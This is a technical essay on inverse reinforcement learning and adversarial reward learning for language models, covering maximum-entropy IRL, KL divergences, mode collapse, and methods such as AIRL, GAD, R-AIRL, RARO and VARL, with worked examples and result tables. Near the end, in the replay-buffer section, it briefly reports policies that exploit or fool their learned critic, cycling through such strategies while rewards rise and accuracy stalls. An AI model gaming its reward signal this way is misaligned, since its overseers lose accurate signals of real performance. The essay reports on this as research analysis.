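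In the example, θ = ln 49.5 ≈ 3.90, which gives probabilities of 0.495 for algebra, 0.495 for geometry and 0.01 for the blend. The entropy is 0.74 nats, compared with 0.11 for the collapsed policy. Maximum entropy keeps both methods but loses the expert's 60/39 split, because validity does not distinguish between them.

### Why fitting the reward minimizes forward KL

The same θ comes out of maximum likelihood. For any distribution of the exponential form,

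KL(expert ‖ q) = −(expert's entropy) − θF + ln Z

Only the last two terms depend on θ. The derivative of ln Z is the average of f under q, so the gradient of the log-likelihood is

F − Σ q f = expert average − policy average

At θ = 0 the three traces are equally likely, the policy's average validity is 0.667, and the gradient is 0.323, so θ rises. It stops rising when the policy's average validity matches the expert's, which is the constraint we started from. When the reward is linear in the features, any local optimum is also global. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) skips the entropy argument and defines the problem as minimizing the KL from the expert's trajectories to the model's.

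Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning minimizes forward KL within a family of distributions, and the reward's features limit which distributions that family contains. The fitted distribution above still has a forward KL of 0.022 nats. Adding a second feature for geometry would bring it to zero, with a reward for geometry 0.43 lower than for algebra. A neural network reward can learn such distinctions by itself. But a completely unrestricted reward would have the same optimum as cloning and the same tendency to memorize, because it could assign an enormous reward to each recorded trace and none to anything else.

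If the method has an advantage over cloning, it comes from the restriction. Suppose the recordings for one problem happen to contain no geometric solution. A clone that fits them perfectly gives geometry zero probability, while a reward that depends only on validity still gives it half of the valid probability, provided the reward scores a geometric solution as valid. Joshi and colleagues also rely on grading rules being simple.

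### Equal traces, unequal methods

The example treats each method as a single trace, but a method may have many. Maximum entropy gives equal probability to equally rewarded traces, so if there were three ways to write the algebra and one to write the geometry, their shares of the probability would be about 0.74 and 0.25.

Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes between two points, two of which share their first stretch of road. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that divides probability among the choices at each junction gives 50% to the separate route and 25% to each of the others. Neither split is obviously right for solution methods. Counting whole traces favors the method that can be worded in the most ways, and the number of possible wordings grows exponentially with length.

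The plain version has a worse problem with text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²³⁵⁰ strings of 500 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. A maximum-entropy model initially assigns all these strings equal probability, so the reward would have to suppress every gibberish one.

Ziebart and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem. They used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, about 13,000 trips before filtering, and described each route by 22 features. To keep the computation manageable, they considered only a limited class of reasonably good routes. Their predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the real ones, compared with 77.7% for the best alternative. Their model also gave the drivers' routes an average log-probability of −6.85, compared with −7.91 for a junction-by-junction model, so a typical real route was almost three times as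 likely under their model. Log-probability is a better measure of variety here, since the shared-distance score considers only the single most likely route.

(Road networks are close to deterministic, and so is writing, where adding a token always produces the same new prefix. When the environment is random, researchers generally use a variant based on causal entropy, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe as the most popular form of IRL.)

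### The reference policy decides the shares

Language-model training narrows the field with a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The policy now maximizes

average reward − β KL(policy ‖ reference)

and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum in a few lines with the same kind of constrained maximization:

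q ∝ reference × exp(reward/β)

This is known as exponential tilting. *Advantage Matching* (2026) notes that a uniform reference recovers the maximum-entropy version. For any other reference, the penalty amounts to an entropy bonus plus an extra reward of β ln(reference) for each trace. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states this identity as a lemma.

Suppose the reference writes algebra 90% of the time, geometry 5% and the blend 5%, so 95% of its traces are valid. To match the expert's 99%, the reward must multiply the weight of valid traces by 5.21, which means reward/β = ln 5.21 ≈ 1.65.

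| Distribution | Algebra | Geometry | Blend | Forward KL from the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Maximum entropy, validity only | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Reference | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Reference tilted by validity | 0.938 | 0.052 | 0.01 | 0.52 |

Tilting cuts the probability of the blends by a factor of five, but algebra is still 18 times as likely as geometry. The reward determines which traces are acceptable, and the reference determines their relative probabilities. Although θ is the maximum-likelihood fit, forward KL has barely changed.

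GX-Chen and colleagues stress that the reward, the reference, and the type and strength of regularization together define the target, and that under common settings the target itself concentrates its probability. No optimization error is involved. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes from the same formula that the policy can't collapse if the reference gives every option some probability, because the optimum then does too. That is true only if collapse means a probability of exactly zero. A method that the reference uses once in a million attempts stays in the optimum at about that rate, so it would almost certainly be missing from a sample of 64 solutions.

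A reward can correct the reference if it distinguishes the methods. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example in which the reward is positive for outputs the reference underweights relative to the target and negative for those it overweights. In our example, the reward for geometry would have to be 2.46β higher than the reward for algebra to recover the expert's split. Learning a reward from demonstrations could in principle produce this gap, because the demonstrations use geometry far more often than the policy does. A checker that only marks answers right or wrong could not produce it, because it gives correct solutions the same reward whichever method they use.

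The strength β also means different things for different references. For a reward of 1 for valid traces and 0 for the rest, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* derives

1/β = ln(μ/(1 − μ)) + ln((1 − A)/A)

where A is the reference's share of valid traces and μ is the share at the optimum. Reaching 90% validity takes β = 0.23 if the reference is valid 10% of the time, and β = 0.45 if it is valid half of the time.

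*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) shows both sides of the dependence on the reference in reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Its experiments on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, compared a KL penalty with replaying correct solutions found earlier in training.

| Task | Method | Solution diversity | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.931 | 0.825 |
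| PantryPlan | Replay | 0.557 | 0.797 |
| MathIR | KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.099 | 0.207 |
| MathIR | Replay | 0.039 | 0.816 |

On PantryPlan, the initial policy already had a diversity score of 0.91, and the penalty preserved it without lowering pass@8. On MathIR, the same penalty kept the model from learning much. The tilt formula may explain why. With β = 0.3 and a reward of 1, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of 28. This raises a reference policy that is correct 50% of the time to 97%, but one that is correct 1% of the time to only 22%.

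### Two nested problems

We can compute Z exactly with three traces, but a language model has far too many, so we have to estimate the average in the gradient using samples from a policy trained on the current reward. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) describes this as two loops. The outer loop adjusts the reward to separate the expert from the policy, and the inner loop trains a policy on that reward with an entropy bonus. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trains models to reason from expert answers, using an adversarial method that starts from the reference-policy version of this gradient.

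The two loops minimize different divergences. Write q_r for the reward's distribution, reference × exp(reward/β)/Z. For any policy,

average reward − β KL(policy ‖ reference) = β ln Z − β KL(policy ‖ q_r)

Since Z doesn't depend on the policy, maximizing the left side means minimizing KL(policy ‖ q_r). This is a reverse KL, so the policy step is mode-seeking even though the reward step is mode-covering.

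In the plain maximum-entropy example, the fitted reward is 3.90 for a valid trace, and its distribution is (0.495, 0.495, 0.01). If the policy step gets stuck at (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the policy's reverse KL to the reward's distribution is 0.63 nats. All of this is missing entropy, because both distributions earn the same average reward. The reward step can't correct this because the policy already matches the expert's average validity, so the gradient is zero, as with a discriminator that can't distinguish the two methods. The outer loop has converged to a distribution that covers both methods, but the policy that people will use has collapsed onto one.

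If the reward distinguished the methods, it would keep rising for geometric solutions, but the policy would still have to sample one to receive that reward, as in adversarial training.

A weak entropy bonus can also cause collapse. Suppose a richer reward fits the expert exactly, so that algebra earns 0.43 more than geometry. A policy trained on it with an entropy weight of 1 reproduces the 60/39 split. With a weight of 0.1, the exponent is ten times as large, and algebra's share becomes 98.7%. With no entropy bonus it is 100%. While both loops are running, the reward step would correct the excess algebra by shrinking the reward difference. But this correction stops if someone freezes the reward and continues training the policy, or uses the reward to train another model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar argument about reinforcement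 learning in general, that maximizing expected reward creates the pressure toward collapse and a KL term only opposes it.

A policy with limited capacity can also lose valid solutions in the policy step. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* isolates this step in a model small enough to compute exactly, with three tokens and 27 sequences of length three. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. The policy's choice of last token can depend only on the middle one, so it cannot represent the ideal distribution over the nine valid sequences. At β = 0.2, the best policy that training found put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one.

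The paper calls this dramatically worse than what the policy class can achieve, since a forward-KL fit in the same class stays much closer to the ideal distribution. But that fit produces valid outputs only 39% of the time, hardly better than the starting model's 35%. Whether it is the better policy depends on having a checker that can discard the invalid 61%.

The policy still collapsed at small β under gradient descent, even when it could look at both earlier tokens and so represent the ideal distribution exactly. The paper attributes this to the strong pull toward validity early in training.

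A collapsed policy can also distort the learned reward. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) discusses guided cost learning, which estimates Z by averaging exp(reward)/q over policy samples. In our example the true Z is 100. Under the collapsed policy, an algebraic sample contributes 50.5 and a geometric one 4,950. A batch that contains only algebraic samples therefore underestimates Z by about half, and a batch with one geometric trace can greatly overestimate it. The remedy is to draw half of the samples from the expert's recordings. A geometric trace then has a probability of 0.20 and contributes about 248, which makes the estimate far steadier. This fixes the reward step but does not change the policy step.

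### Why AIRL has two descriptions

The literature describes AIRL both as maximum-entropy IRL and as reverse-KL minimization. Finn and colleagues' paper, on which AIRL builds, explains how both can be right. AIRL's discriminator D combines the policy's probability q with a learned term that stands in for the expert's probability. In Finn and colleagues' version, this term is the distribution defined by the reward, q_r = exp(reward)/Z, so training the discriminator trains the reward. The policy step then minimizes KL(policy ‖ q_r), as in maximum-entropy IRL.

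The match for the reward step is less exact. Finn and colleagues prove that the discriminator's gradient equals the likelihood gradient when the sampling weights use the reward's distribution in place of the expert's unknown one. If the policy matches the reward's distribution (q = q_r), D is one half everywhere. The discriminator's gradient is then half of "expert average minus policy average", so it points in the same direction as the likelihood gradient. Otherwise, the two updates can differ.

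Whether the algorithm as a whole minimizes forward or reverse KL depends on whether the policy or the reward converges first. If the policy can always reach q_r, the distribution defined by the reward, training searches over rewards for the smallest KL(expert ‖ q_r), which is forward KL. If the reward is flexible enough for q_r to match the expert's distribution first, the policy then minimizes KL(policy ‖ expert), which is reverse KL. Ghasemipour and colleagues assume an optimal discriminator, which is the second case, and conclude that AIRL solves the maximum-entropy problem "by minimizing the reverse KL divergence".

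Finn and colleagues also consider the second case the usual one, because it is easier to build a flexible reward than a flexible policy. A policy of limited capacity would then seek modes even though the reward was fitted by maximum likelihood. They expect this to make samples less varied but keep them realistic, which they regard as an advantage over cloning. That advantage depends on the reward, however. If a weak reward scores a blend of solutions as highly as a valid one, a mode-seeking policy can still settle on the blend.

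### Inverse soft Q-learning on language models

One way to avoid a badly trained inner loop is to remove the loop, as *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) does. It adapts inverse soft Q-learning, a robotics method that expresses the reward in terms of its own optimal policy, so that a single loss trains both the reward and the policy.

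The softmax computes next-token probabilities from a score, or logit, for each token. Adding the same number to all the logits at one position changes nothing, so likelihood training leaves their overall level free. Wulfmeier and colleagues use that level as an estimate of future reward, v = ln Σ exp(logit). Their loss for each expert token is

−ln q(token) + λ(v + ln q(token) − γv′)²

where v is the value before the token, v′ is the value after it, and γ is a discount factor. The expression in parentheses is the reward that the logits imply. With λ = 0 the loss is ordinary SFT. The squared penalty comes from the chi-squared divergence, another f-divergence, so for larger λ the method is neither forward nor reverse KL. (In a side derivation, the paper gives the name "reverse KL" to the divergence that is called forward KL here.)

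The penalty is connected to maximum entropy. If γ = 1 and the value after the last token is zero, the implied rewards of a trace add up to v at the start plus ln q(trace). A penalty of zero at every token would make ln q(trace) equal to −v at the start for every recorded trace. All recorded solutions to a problem would then be equally likely, as Ziebart and colleagues' rule requires for equal rewards. But when a problem has only one recording, the policy can give it a probability of 1, with all values at zero, and both terms of the loss vanish. So the penalty doesn't rule out memorization, and any gain in variety has to come from how it changes learning during training.

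Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the method on T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters and a small PaLM 2 model, using GSM8K's math word problems, two kinds of summarization and English-to-German translation. They measured diversity by Self-BLEU, the word overlap between a model's samples. They describe the gains in task performance over likelihood training as small but notable, with clear improvements in accuracy on mathematics, and the gain in diversity as larger. Adding an entropy bonus to likelihood training sharply reduced performance.

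In translation, likelihood training reached a test BLEU score of 32.3, and the new loss reached 34.6 at the value of λ with the best validation score. Every positive λ they tried did better than zero. On small subsets of one summarization data set, likelihood training overfitted and its scores declined, while scores with the new loss did not. This fits the idea that the penalty changes the course of training. The new loss slowed training moderately, from 1.03 to 1.36 seconds per update for the largest T5 model.

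Wulfmeier and colleagues also trained a version that adds the policy's own samples to the expert's. For the smallest T5 model on GSM8K, this barely changed accuracy but considerably improved diversity. Training a policy on its own samples therefore doesn't necessarily make it less diverse, at least when the expert's traces remain in the loss. GAIL had to start from a checkpoint trained with likelihood, and they had great trouble stabilizing it on PaLM 2. Their GAIL reward was always positive, so each additional token could increase the total. On one summarization task, the policy often wrote until it reached the length limit unless they added a likelihood term.

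These results are encouraging for variety in general, but they are weak evidence of variety in solution methods. Self-BLEU falls even when a model only rewords the same algebra, and Wulfmeier and colleagues acknowledge that their diversity measures are limited. The models are also small and old by current standards, and their GSM8K solutions are short.

Another reason for caution is that the learned reward tracks correctness poorly. Its rank correlation with output quality was 0.64 for one summarization measure and 0.43 for translation, but only 0.17 for correct answers on GSM8K. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that correctness is hard to learn because it depends only on the final number in the trace. A reward so weakly correlated with correctness can't reliably separate valid solutions from blends, which is all the reward in the distance problem had to do.

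## Adversarial rewards for chains of thought, and the penalty on correct but different solutions

Adversarial training carries a particular risk that the reward will barely track correctness, because the discriminator is trained only to tell the expert's traces from the policy's. Correctness helps it do this if the expert is right more often than the policy, but so do wording, length and choice of method. A correct solution can therefore earn a low reward just because it looks unlike the expert's.

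Since 2025, several groups have trained language models with rewards of this kind. Their designs differ mainly in how much of the policy's output the discriminator receives and which examples it is trained to score highly.

### What source detection penalizes

The distance problem can also be solved with vectors. The shortest path from the origin to the line 3x + 4y = 25 runs in the direction (3, 4) and meets the line at the point (3, 4), because 3·3 + 4·4 = 25. That point is 5 units from the origin. If the policy sometimes writes this solution and the expert never does, the best discriminator gives it D = 0, the same score as gibberish. This is the correct output for the discriminator, because a divergence from the expert treats all probability on traces the expert never writes as wasted, even if the traces are valid.

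Style can outweigh correctness even when the expert and the policy write overlapping traces. Suppose 99% of the expert's traces are correct and 95% are terse, while 60% of the policy's are correct and 5% are terse, with style and correctness independent in both. The best discriminator then gives these scores:

| Trace | Expert's probability | Policy's probability | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, terse | 0.9405 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
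| Correct, wordy | 0.0495 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Wrong, terse | 0.0095 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Wrong, wordy | 0.0005 | 0.38 | 0.001 |

A wrong answer in the expert's terse style scores four times as high as a correct answer in the policy's own style. With AIRL's reward, ln(p/q), being correct adds 4.2 and being terse adds 5.9.

The penalty is worse when few expert solutions are recorded. If the only recorded solution to the distance problem is algebraic, a discriminator that has memorized it can give every geometric solution a lower score, even though 39% of experts would write one. A discriminator that generalizes across similar problems would avoid this, just as a cloned policy can keep both methods by generalizing.

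*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic, arguing that superficial cues can serve as a curriculum. Once the policy has copied a cue, that cue no longer reveals a trace's source, and the discriminator has to rely on less superficial differences. This happens in the example. If the policy becomes terse 95% of the time, D is 0.62 for every correct trace and 0.02 for every wrong one. But the policy can also copy the choice of method, so the pressure that removes wordiness would remove the vector solution too.

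### Scoring whole responses

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, introduced generative adversarial distillation (GAD), in which the source penalty applies in full. The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, a proprietary model that provides text but no probabilities. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added scoring head. It reads the prompt and a whole response and outputs a score s, and training minimizes

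−ln σ(s(teacher's response) − s(student's response))

where σ is the logistic function. Only the teacher's responses count as positive. The student's reward is the score of its own response, and it learns by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses per prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best score under this loss is ln(p/q) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. The constant has no effect in GRPO, and the remaining term, ln(p/q), is AIRL's reward. Small policy updates against an ideal GAD discriminator would therefore reduce reverse KL.

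A toy experiment by Chi and colleagues is consistent with this. The teacher was a mixture of Gaussians over ten possible outputs, and the student was a single Gaussian, so here too the student lacked the capacity to copy the teacher. Supervised fine-tuning spread the student's probability over all the outputs, while GAD concentrated it on modes the student could reach. Chi and colleagues write that mode-seeking makes distillation of language models more effective, but they did not measure how varied the trained models' responses were.

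GPT-4o rated the quality of responses to 500 held-out chat prompts against its own answers, with 50 meaning parity. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 48.7 before training, 49.2 after supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's responses and 50.8 after GAD. The 14-billion-parameter version reached 52.1 with GAD, slightly above the teacher's 51.7.

The GAD students did not copy the teacher closely. The 14B student shared fewer short word sequences with the teacher than its fine-tuned counterpart did, and the 7B student averaged 414 tokens per response, compared with the teacher's 329. A perfect source detector would have punished the extra length. (It may also have helped the scores, since GPT-4o's instructions listed level of detail as a criterion.)

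Ma and colleagues trained students on the same collection of teacher responses and used three other judges to compare the methods. GAD's average lead over supervised fine-tuning ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 points, depending on the student and the judge. All of these experiments used chat responses, where style is a large part of what the student should learn. A penalty on style is harder to justify in mathematics.

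### Counting matching answers as positive

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) describes R-AIRL, a method whose discriminator, or critic, takes the whole chain of thought as input. The discriminator's positive examples are the expert's traces and every policy trace that reaches the expert's answer to the same problem. The negative examples are policy traces with a different answer and expert traces with deliberate errors. For arithmetic, these errors are flipped operators, altered numbers, and final answers swapped with intermediate results.

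Both sides now contain text by the policy and text in the expert's style, so style is a much weaker clue. Fanconi and colleagues tested the change with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on GSM8K's grade-school math problems. In the table, ranking quality (AUROC) is the chance that the critic scores a random correct trace above a random incorrect one.

| What the critic learns from | pass@1 | Ranking quality | Gain from picking the best of 16 |
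|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels, no answer agreement | 31% | 62% | +4 points |
| Answer agreement | 56% | 77% | +8 |
| With altered numbers | 58% | 78% | +10 |
| With swapped numbers | 56% | 84% | +15 |
| With flipped operators | 56% | 85% | +18 |

The correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 without answer agreement to 0.47 with it, and to 0.54 with all the corruptions. The correlation between reward and correct formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11 with all the corruptions.

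This is the most direct evidence that source detection harms reasoning, although it comes from one model and one data set. Only part of the 25-point gain comes from removing the penalty. Another part comes from giving the critic information about which traces are correct, because on GSM8K, checking whether the policy's number matches the expert's is nearly the same as checking whether it is right. Fanconi and colleagues nonetheless describe their method as free of verifiers because the answers come from demonstrations.

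The new labels also change the policy's objective, which no longer measures a divergence between expert and policy. A perfect critic would give the maximum reward to every correct trace, whether it used algebra, geometry or vectors. This avoids penalizing the vector solution, but it also removes the extra reward that GAIL and AIRL give to a neglected method, so nothing pushes a collapsed policy to recover geometry.

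Answer agreement penalizes a valid answer that differs from the expert's. Suppose the task is to make 24 from 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the expert wrote 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 and the policy writes (1 + 2 + 3) × 4, the answers don't match, so the policy's solution becomes a negative example. The three benchmarks that Fanconi and colleagues used avoid this problem because each question has a single accepted answer.

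### One score per trace or one per token

R-AIRL can score a trace once at the end (sparse), every 15 tokens (interval) or at every token (dense). The table compares the resulting pass@1 with that of supervised fine-tuning on the same expert traces. MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and MedReason contains medical exam questions.

| Benchmark | Model | Fine-tuning | Sparse | Interval | Dense |
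|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 |
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 66.5 |
| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 75.1 |
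| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.2 |

With the best of its three settings, R-AIRL beats fine-tuning in seven of the nine cases, though this selection gives it an advantage. The gains are large on GSM8K, but most of the others are only one or two points. People wrote GSM8K's expert solutions, while the models already had a fluent style of their own, so fine-tuning them to imitate the solutions token by token may have made them lose some of their existing ability.

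Dense rewards did worst on Qwen2.5-7B, at 38.4% compared with 85.8% for sparse ones. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the critic's mistakes in scoring individual tokens, which make the reward noisier. The token labels are also poor, because every token in a policy trace with the wrong answer counts as negative, including those in the correct steps before the error. The opening line of a geometric solution then gets a lower score if the policy often makes mistakes later in such solutions. A dense reward could therefore discourage a method that the policy hasn't yet mastered, even in traces where it works.

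Dense scores can still help locate errors. Fanconi and colleagues changed one operator or number in correct GSM8K solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With dense scoring and a Llama critic, the drop was within seven tokens of the change 81% of the time, about 48 percentage points above chance. The error in a blend occurs where the solution switches methods, so such a critic might detect blends too, but the test did not include any.

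Fanconi and colleagues say that dense rewards are more prone to "adversarial mode collapse". To reduce instability, they use a replay buffer of the 50 most recent batches, three critic updates for each policy update, and limits on extreme rewards. They also suggest trying a Wasserstein loss. Their evidence, however, is that rewards rise while accuracy doesn't. This shows that the critic's rewards no longer track accuracy, which could happen whether the policy was writing one kind of solution or many.

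### Comparing final answers, with ties

RARO, a method from Cai and colleagues, builds on the likelihood gradient of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and uses one language model as both policy and critic. The policy writes a chain of thought and a final answer. The critic reads the question and two final answers, one from the expert and one from the policy, but not the chain of thought. It reasons about the answers, then picks one or declares a tie.

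On mathematics, the critic earns 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for picking the policy's. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. The critic therefore does best to declare a tie unless it is more than 55% sure which answer is the expert's. If both answers are the same, a guess earns the critic 0.5 on average, so it should declare a tie, and the policy reliably earns 0.6. Without ties, the same correct answer would earn the policy 1 or 0 at random.

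The critic receives only the final answer, which is 5 whether the policy used algebra, geometry or vectors. The reward can still favor one method indirectly if the policy reaches the right answer more often with it. Long methods are also at a disadvantage, because training excludes any trace over the length limit.

Ties partly protect valid answers that differ from the expert's. A critic that only checks the arithmetic can't tell whether the expert wrote 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 or (1 + 2 + 3) × 4, so it should declare a tie. But if it learns that this expert prefers to use only multiplication, it can get a reward of 1 instead of 0.55 by picking the first answer, which brings back the source penalty. The critic's instructions discourage this by asking which answer is correct, although its reward depends on picking the expert's.

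Even a slight preference for one valid answer could matter, because RARO penalizes departures from its reference policy with a weight of only β = 0.001. By the tilt formula, if one valid answer's average reward is 0.01 higher than another's, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds in favor of that answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Training stops far short of that optimum, and the critic keeps changing, but the penalty is too weak to preserve both answers by itself.

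Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Countdown, in which the model combines four integers to make 24, and on DeepMath, a large collection of general mathematics problems. GPT-5 supplied the expert answers for Countdown. The table gives accuracy with a limit of 2,048 tokens.

| Task and model size | Before training | Fine-tuning on answers | RARO | Training with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
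| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4% | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

RARO nearly matches training with a verifier on Countdown, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. On DeepMath, where the critic may have to solve the problem itself to judge the answers, RARO trails it by seven to ten points.

The fine-tuned models were trained only on answers, so comparing RARO with them gives little evidence about behavior cloning on chains of thought. On Countdown, their accuracy stayed at 40.7% however many tokens they could use, while RARO's rose from 33.1% with 256 tokens to 61.3% with 4,096. RARO's policy had learned to search. In one published example, it tried 19 expressions that failed before finding 48/(19 − (11 + 6)). The demonstrations contained no such searches, so the policy can't have learned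 this method from the expert.

Removing the tie option lowered the 1.5B model's accuracy on DeepMath from 41.3% to 38.6%. Since each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, this is weak evidence that ties help. Accuracy was 36.9% when the critic judged answers one at a time instead of in pairs. Without its own chain of thought, the critic output a tie every time, and the policy's final accuracy was 35.9%.

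### Replay buffers and cycling

Removing RARO's replay buffer caused the largest drop, to 35.4%. The buffer stores all the policy's past answers and supplies half of the critic's training pairs. Without it, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps. Cai and colleagues conclude that the policy was cycling through a fixed set of strategies that exploited the critic, each of which worked again once the critic had forgotten it. Eventually the critic rated every pair a tie, and learning stopped.

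This resembles mode cycling in image generators, but the strategies here are ways of fooling the critic and need not be different ways of solving the problem. A replay buffer that stops the cycle makes the reward more reliable but does not necessarily preserve any solution method.

Ma and colleagues added a similar buffer to GAD. Half of the discriminator's examples came from a pool of 4,096 earlier comparisons, while the student still learned only from its newest responses. For an ideal discriminator, the reward becomes

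ln(p/((1 − ρ)q + ρh))

where h is the probability of the response under the earlier students and ρ is the share of the pool, here one half. In their example, the teacher gives response A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the current student does the reverse. Without the pool, A earns 2.77 more than B. If earlier students gave each response half the time, the gap shrinks to 2.01. The student still has a reason to return to A, but it is less likely to overshoot. The pool trains only the discriminator, however, so a student that has stopped writing A still gets no samples of A to learn from.

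The buffer raised average scores 1.0 to 2.0 points above GAD's, depending on the student and the judge. In one run that Ma and colleagues examined closely, the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once with the buffer and six times without it. These results support the claim that replay stabilizes training, but Ma and colleagues scored the quality of one response per prompt, which can't show whether the student lost modes.

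Replay did not remove all the instability in RARO. When Cai and colleagues trained a 7B model to write poems, the policy reward, critic reward and validation score all oscillated, despite an upward trend. The final model's poems beat the human ones in 25.0% of comparisons judged by GPT-5, compared with 5.9% for the fine-tuned model. Cai and colleagues ask whether the oscillations reflect several equally valid styles or harmful instability. The tie reward may also have contributed. For poetry it was 0.5, so calling a tie never gave the critic a higher expected reward than guessing, and any hint of the source made guessing better.

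### Verifiers and larger judges

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) combines a discriminator with a verifier in a method called VARL. A wrong output earns 0, and a correct one earns the discriminator's score, D. A correct but unusual output can therefore never score below a wrong one, though it can still score below other correct outputs. If seven correct solutions in a group of eight earn 0.6 and the eighth, correct but unusual, earns 0.2, the average is 0.55. GRPO then makes the unusual solution less likely because its reward is below the average.

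The penalty on correct but different solutions is sometimes intended. In a program repair test, a model trained with the verifier alone learned to rewrite whole functions, despite instructions not to. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as the verifier alone, while keeping edits close in size to human ones. Damani and colleagues removed the chain of thought before passing the repaired program to the discriminator, so the penalty applied to the style of the repair and not to the reasoning behind it. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) restricts the discriminator further, to named properties of a response, so that people can inspect what earns the reward.

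Using D itself as the reward also changes the divergence. Leaving the verifier aside, Damani and colleagues show that maximizing the average of D minimizes the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, Σ (p − q)²/(p + q). That calculation lets D change with the policy. During an actual policy update D is fixed, and by the rule used earlier for GAIL and AIRL, the objective whose derivative is −D is KL(expert ‖ m), where m is the equal mixture of expert and policy. The two can disagree about which policy is better:

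| Objective | Collapsed policy (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | Spread policy (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| Vincze–Le Cam divergence | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| KL(expert ‖ m) | 0.095 | 0.130 |

In the distance problem, the stated divergence favors the spread policy, while the objective that small updates follow favors the collapsed one. Both are finite for any policy, so neither puts an infinite penalty on dropping a mode or writing blends of solutions.

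Bou and colleagues also use D as the reward, but without a verifier. Their method, reinforced adversarial learning (RAL), uses a separate judge that reads the question and a single final answer, then outputs the probability that the answer came from the reference set. On four-digit multiplication, RAL matched training with a verifier when the judge had 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. On a version of Countdown in which the model edits a short program, accuracy after 4,000 steps was higher with a 32-billion-parameter judge than with a verifier.

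These results appear to conflict with two others. Damani and colleagues found that their discriminator alone did not improve the accuracy of program repairs. Chi and colleagues found that a larger discriminator slightly lowered the score of a 3B student trained with GAD, from 48.9 to 47.8. The tasks may explain part of the difference. A product or an arithmetic expression leaves little room for style, so a capable judge has to rely on correctness to tell the sources apart, whereas a program or chat response offers many easier cues. Bou and colleagues also skip judge updates when the judge becomes too accurate, which may stop a large judge from overwhelming the policy.

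### Whether several methods survive

The table compares the five designs by how they treat a correct solution that differs from the demonstration.

| Method | What the discriminator sees | What counts as positive | Different method, same answer | Different valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAD | Whole response | Teacher's responses | Open to the penalty | Open to the penalty |
| R-AIRL | Whole trace | Expert traces, and policy traces with the expert's answer | Protected | Treated as wrong |
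| RARO | Two final answers | Expert's answer, with ties allowed | Invisible | Protected if the critic declares a tie |
| VARL | Selected features of the output | Human outputs | Invisible if the features exclude it | Open to the penalty, but never below a wrong answer |
| RAL | One final answer | Reference answers | Invisible | Open to the penalty |

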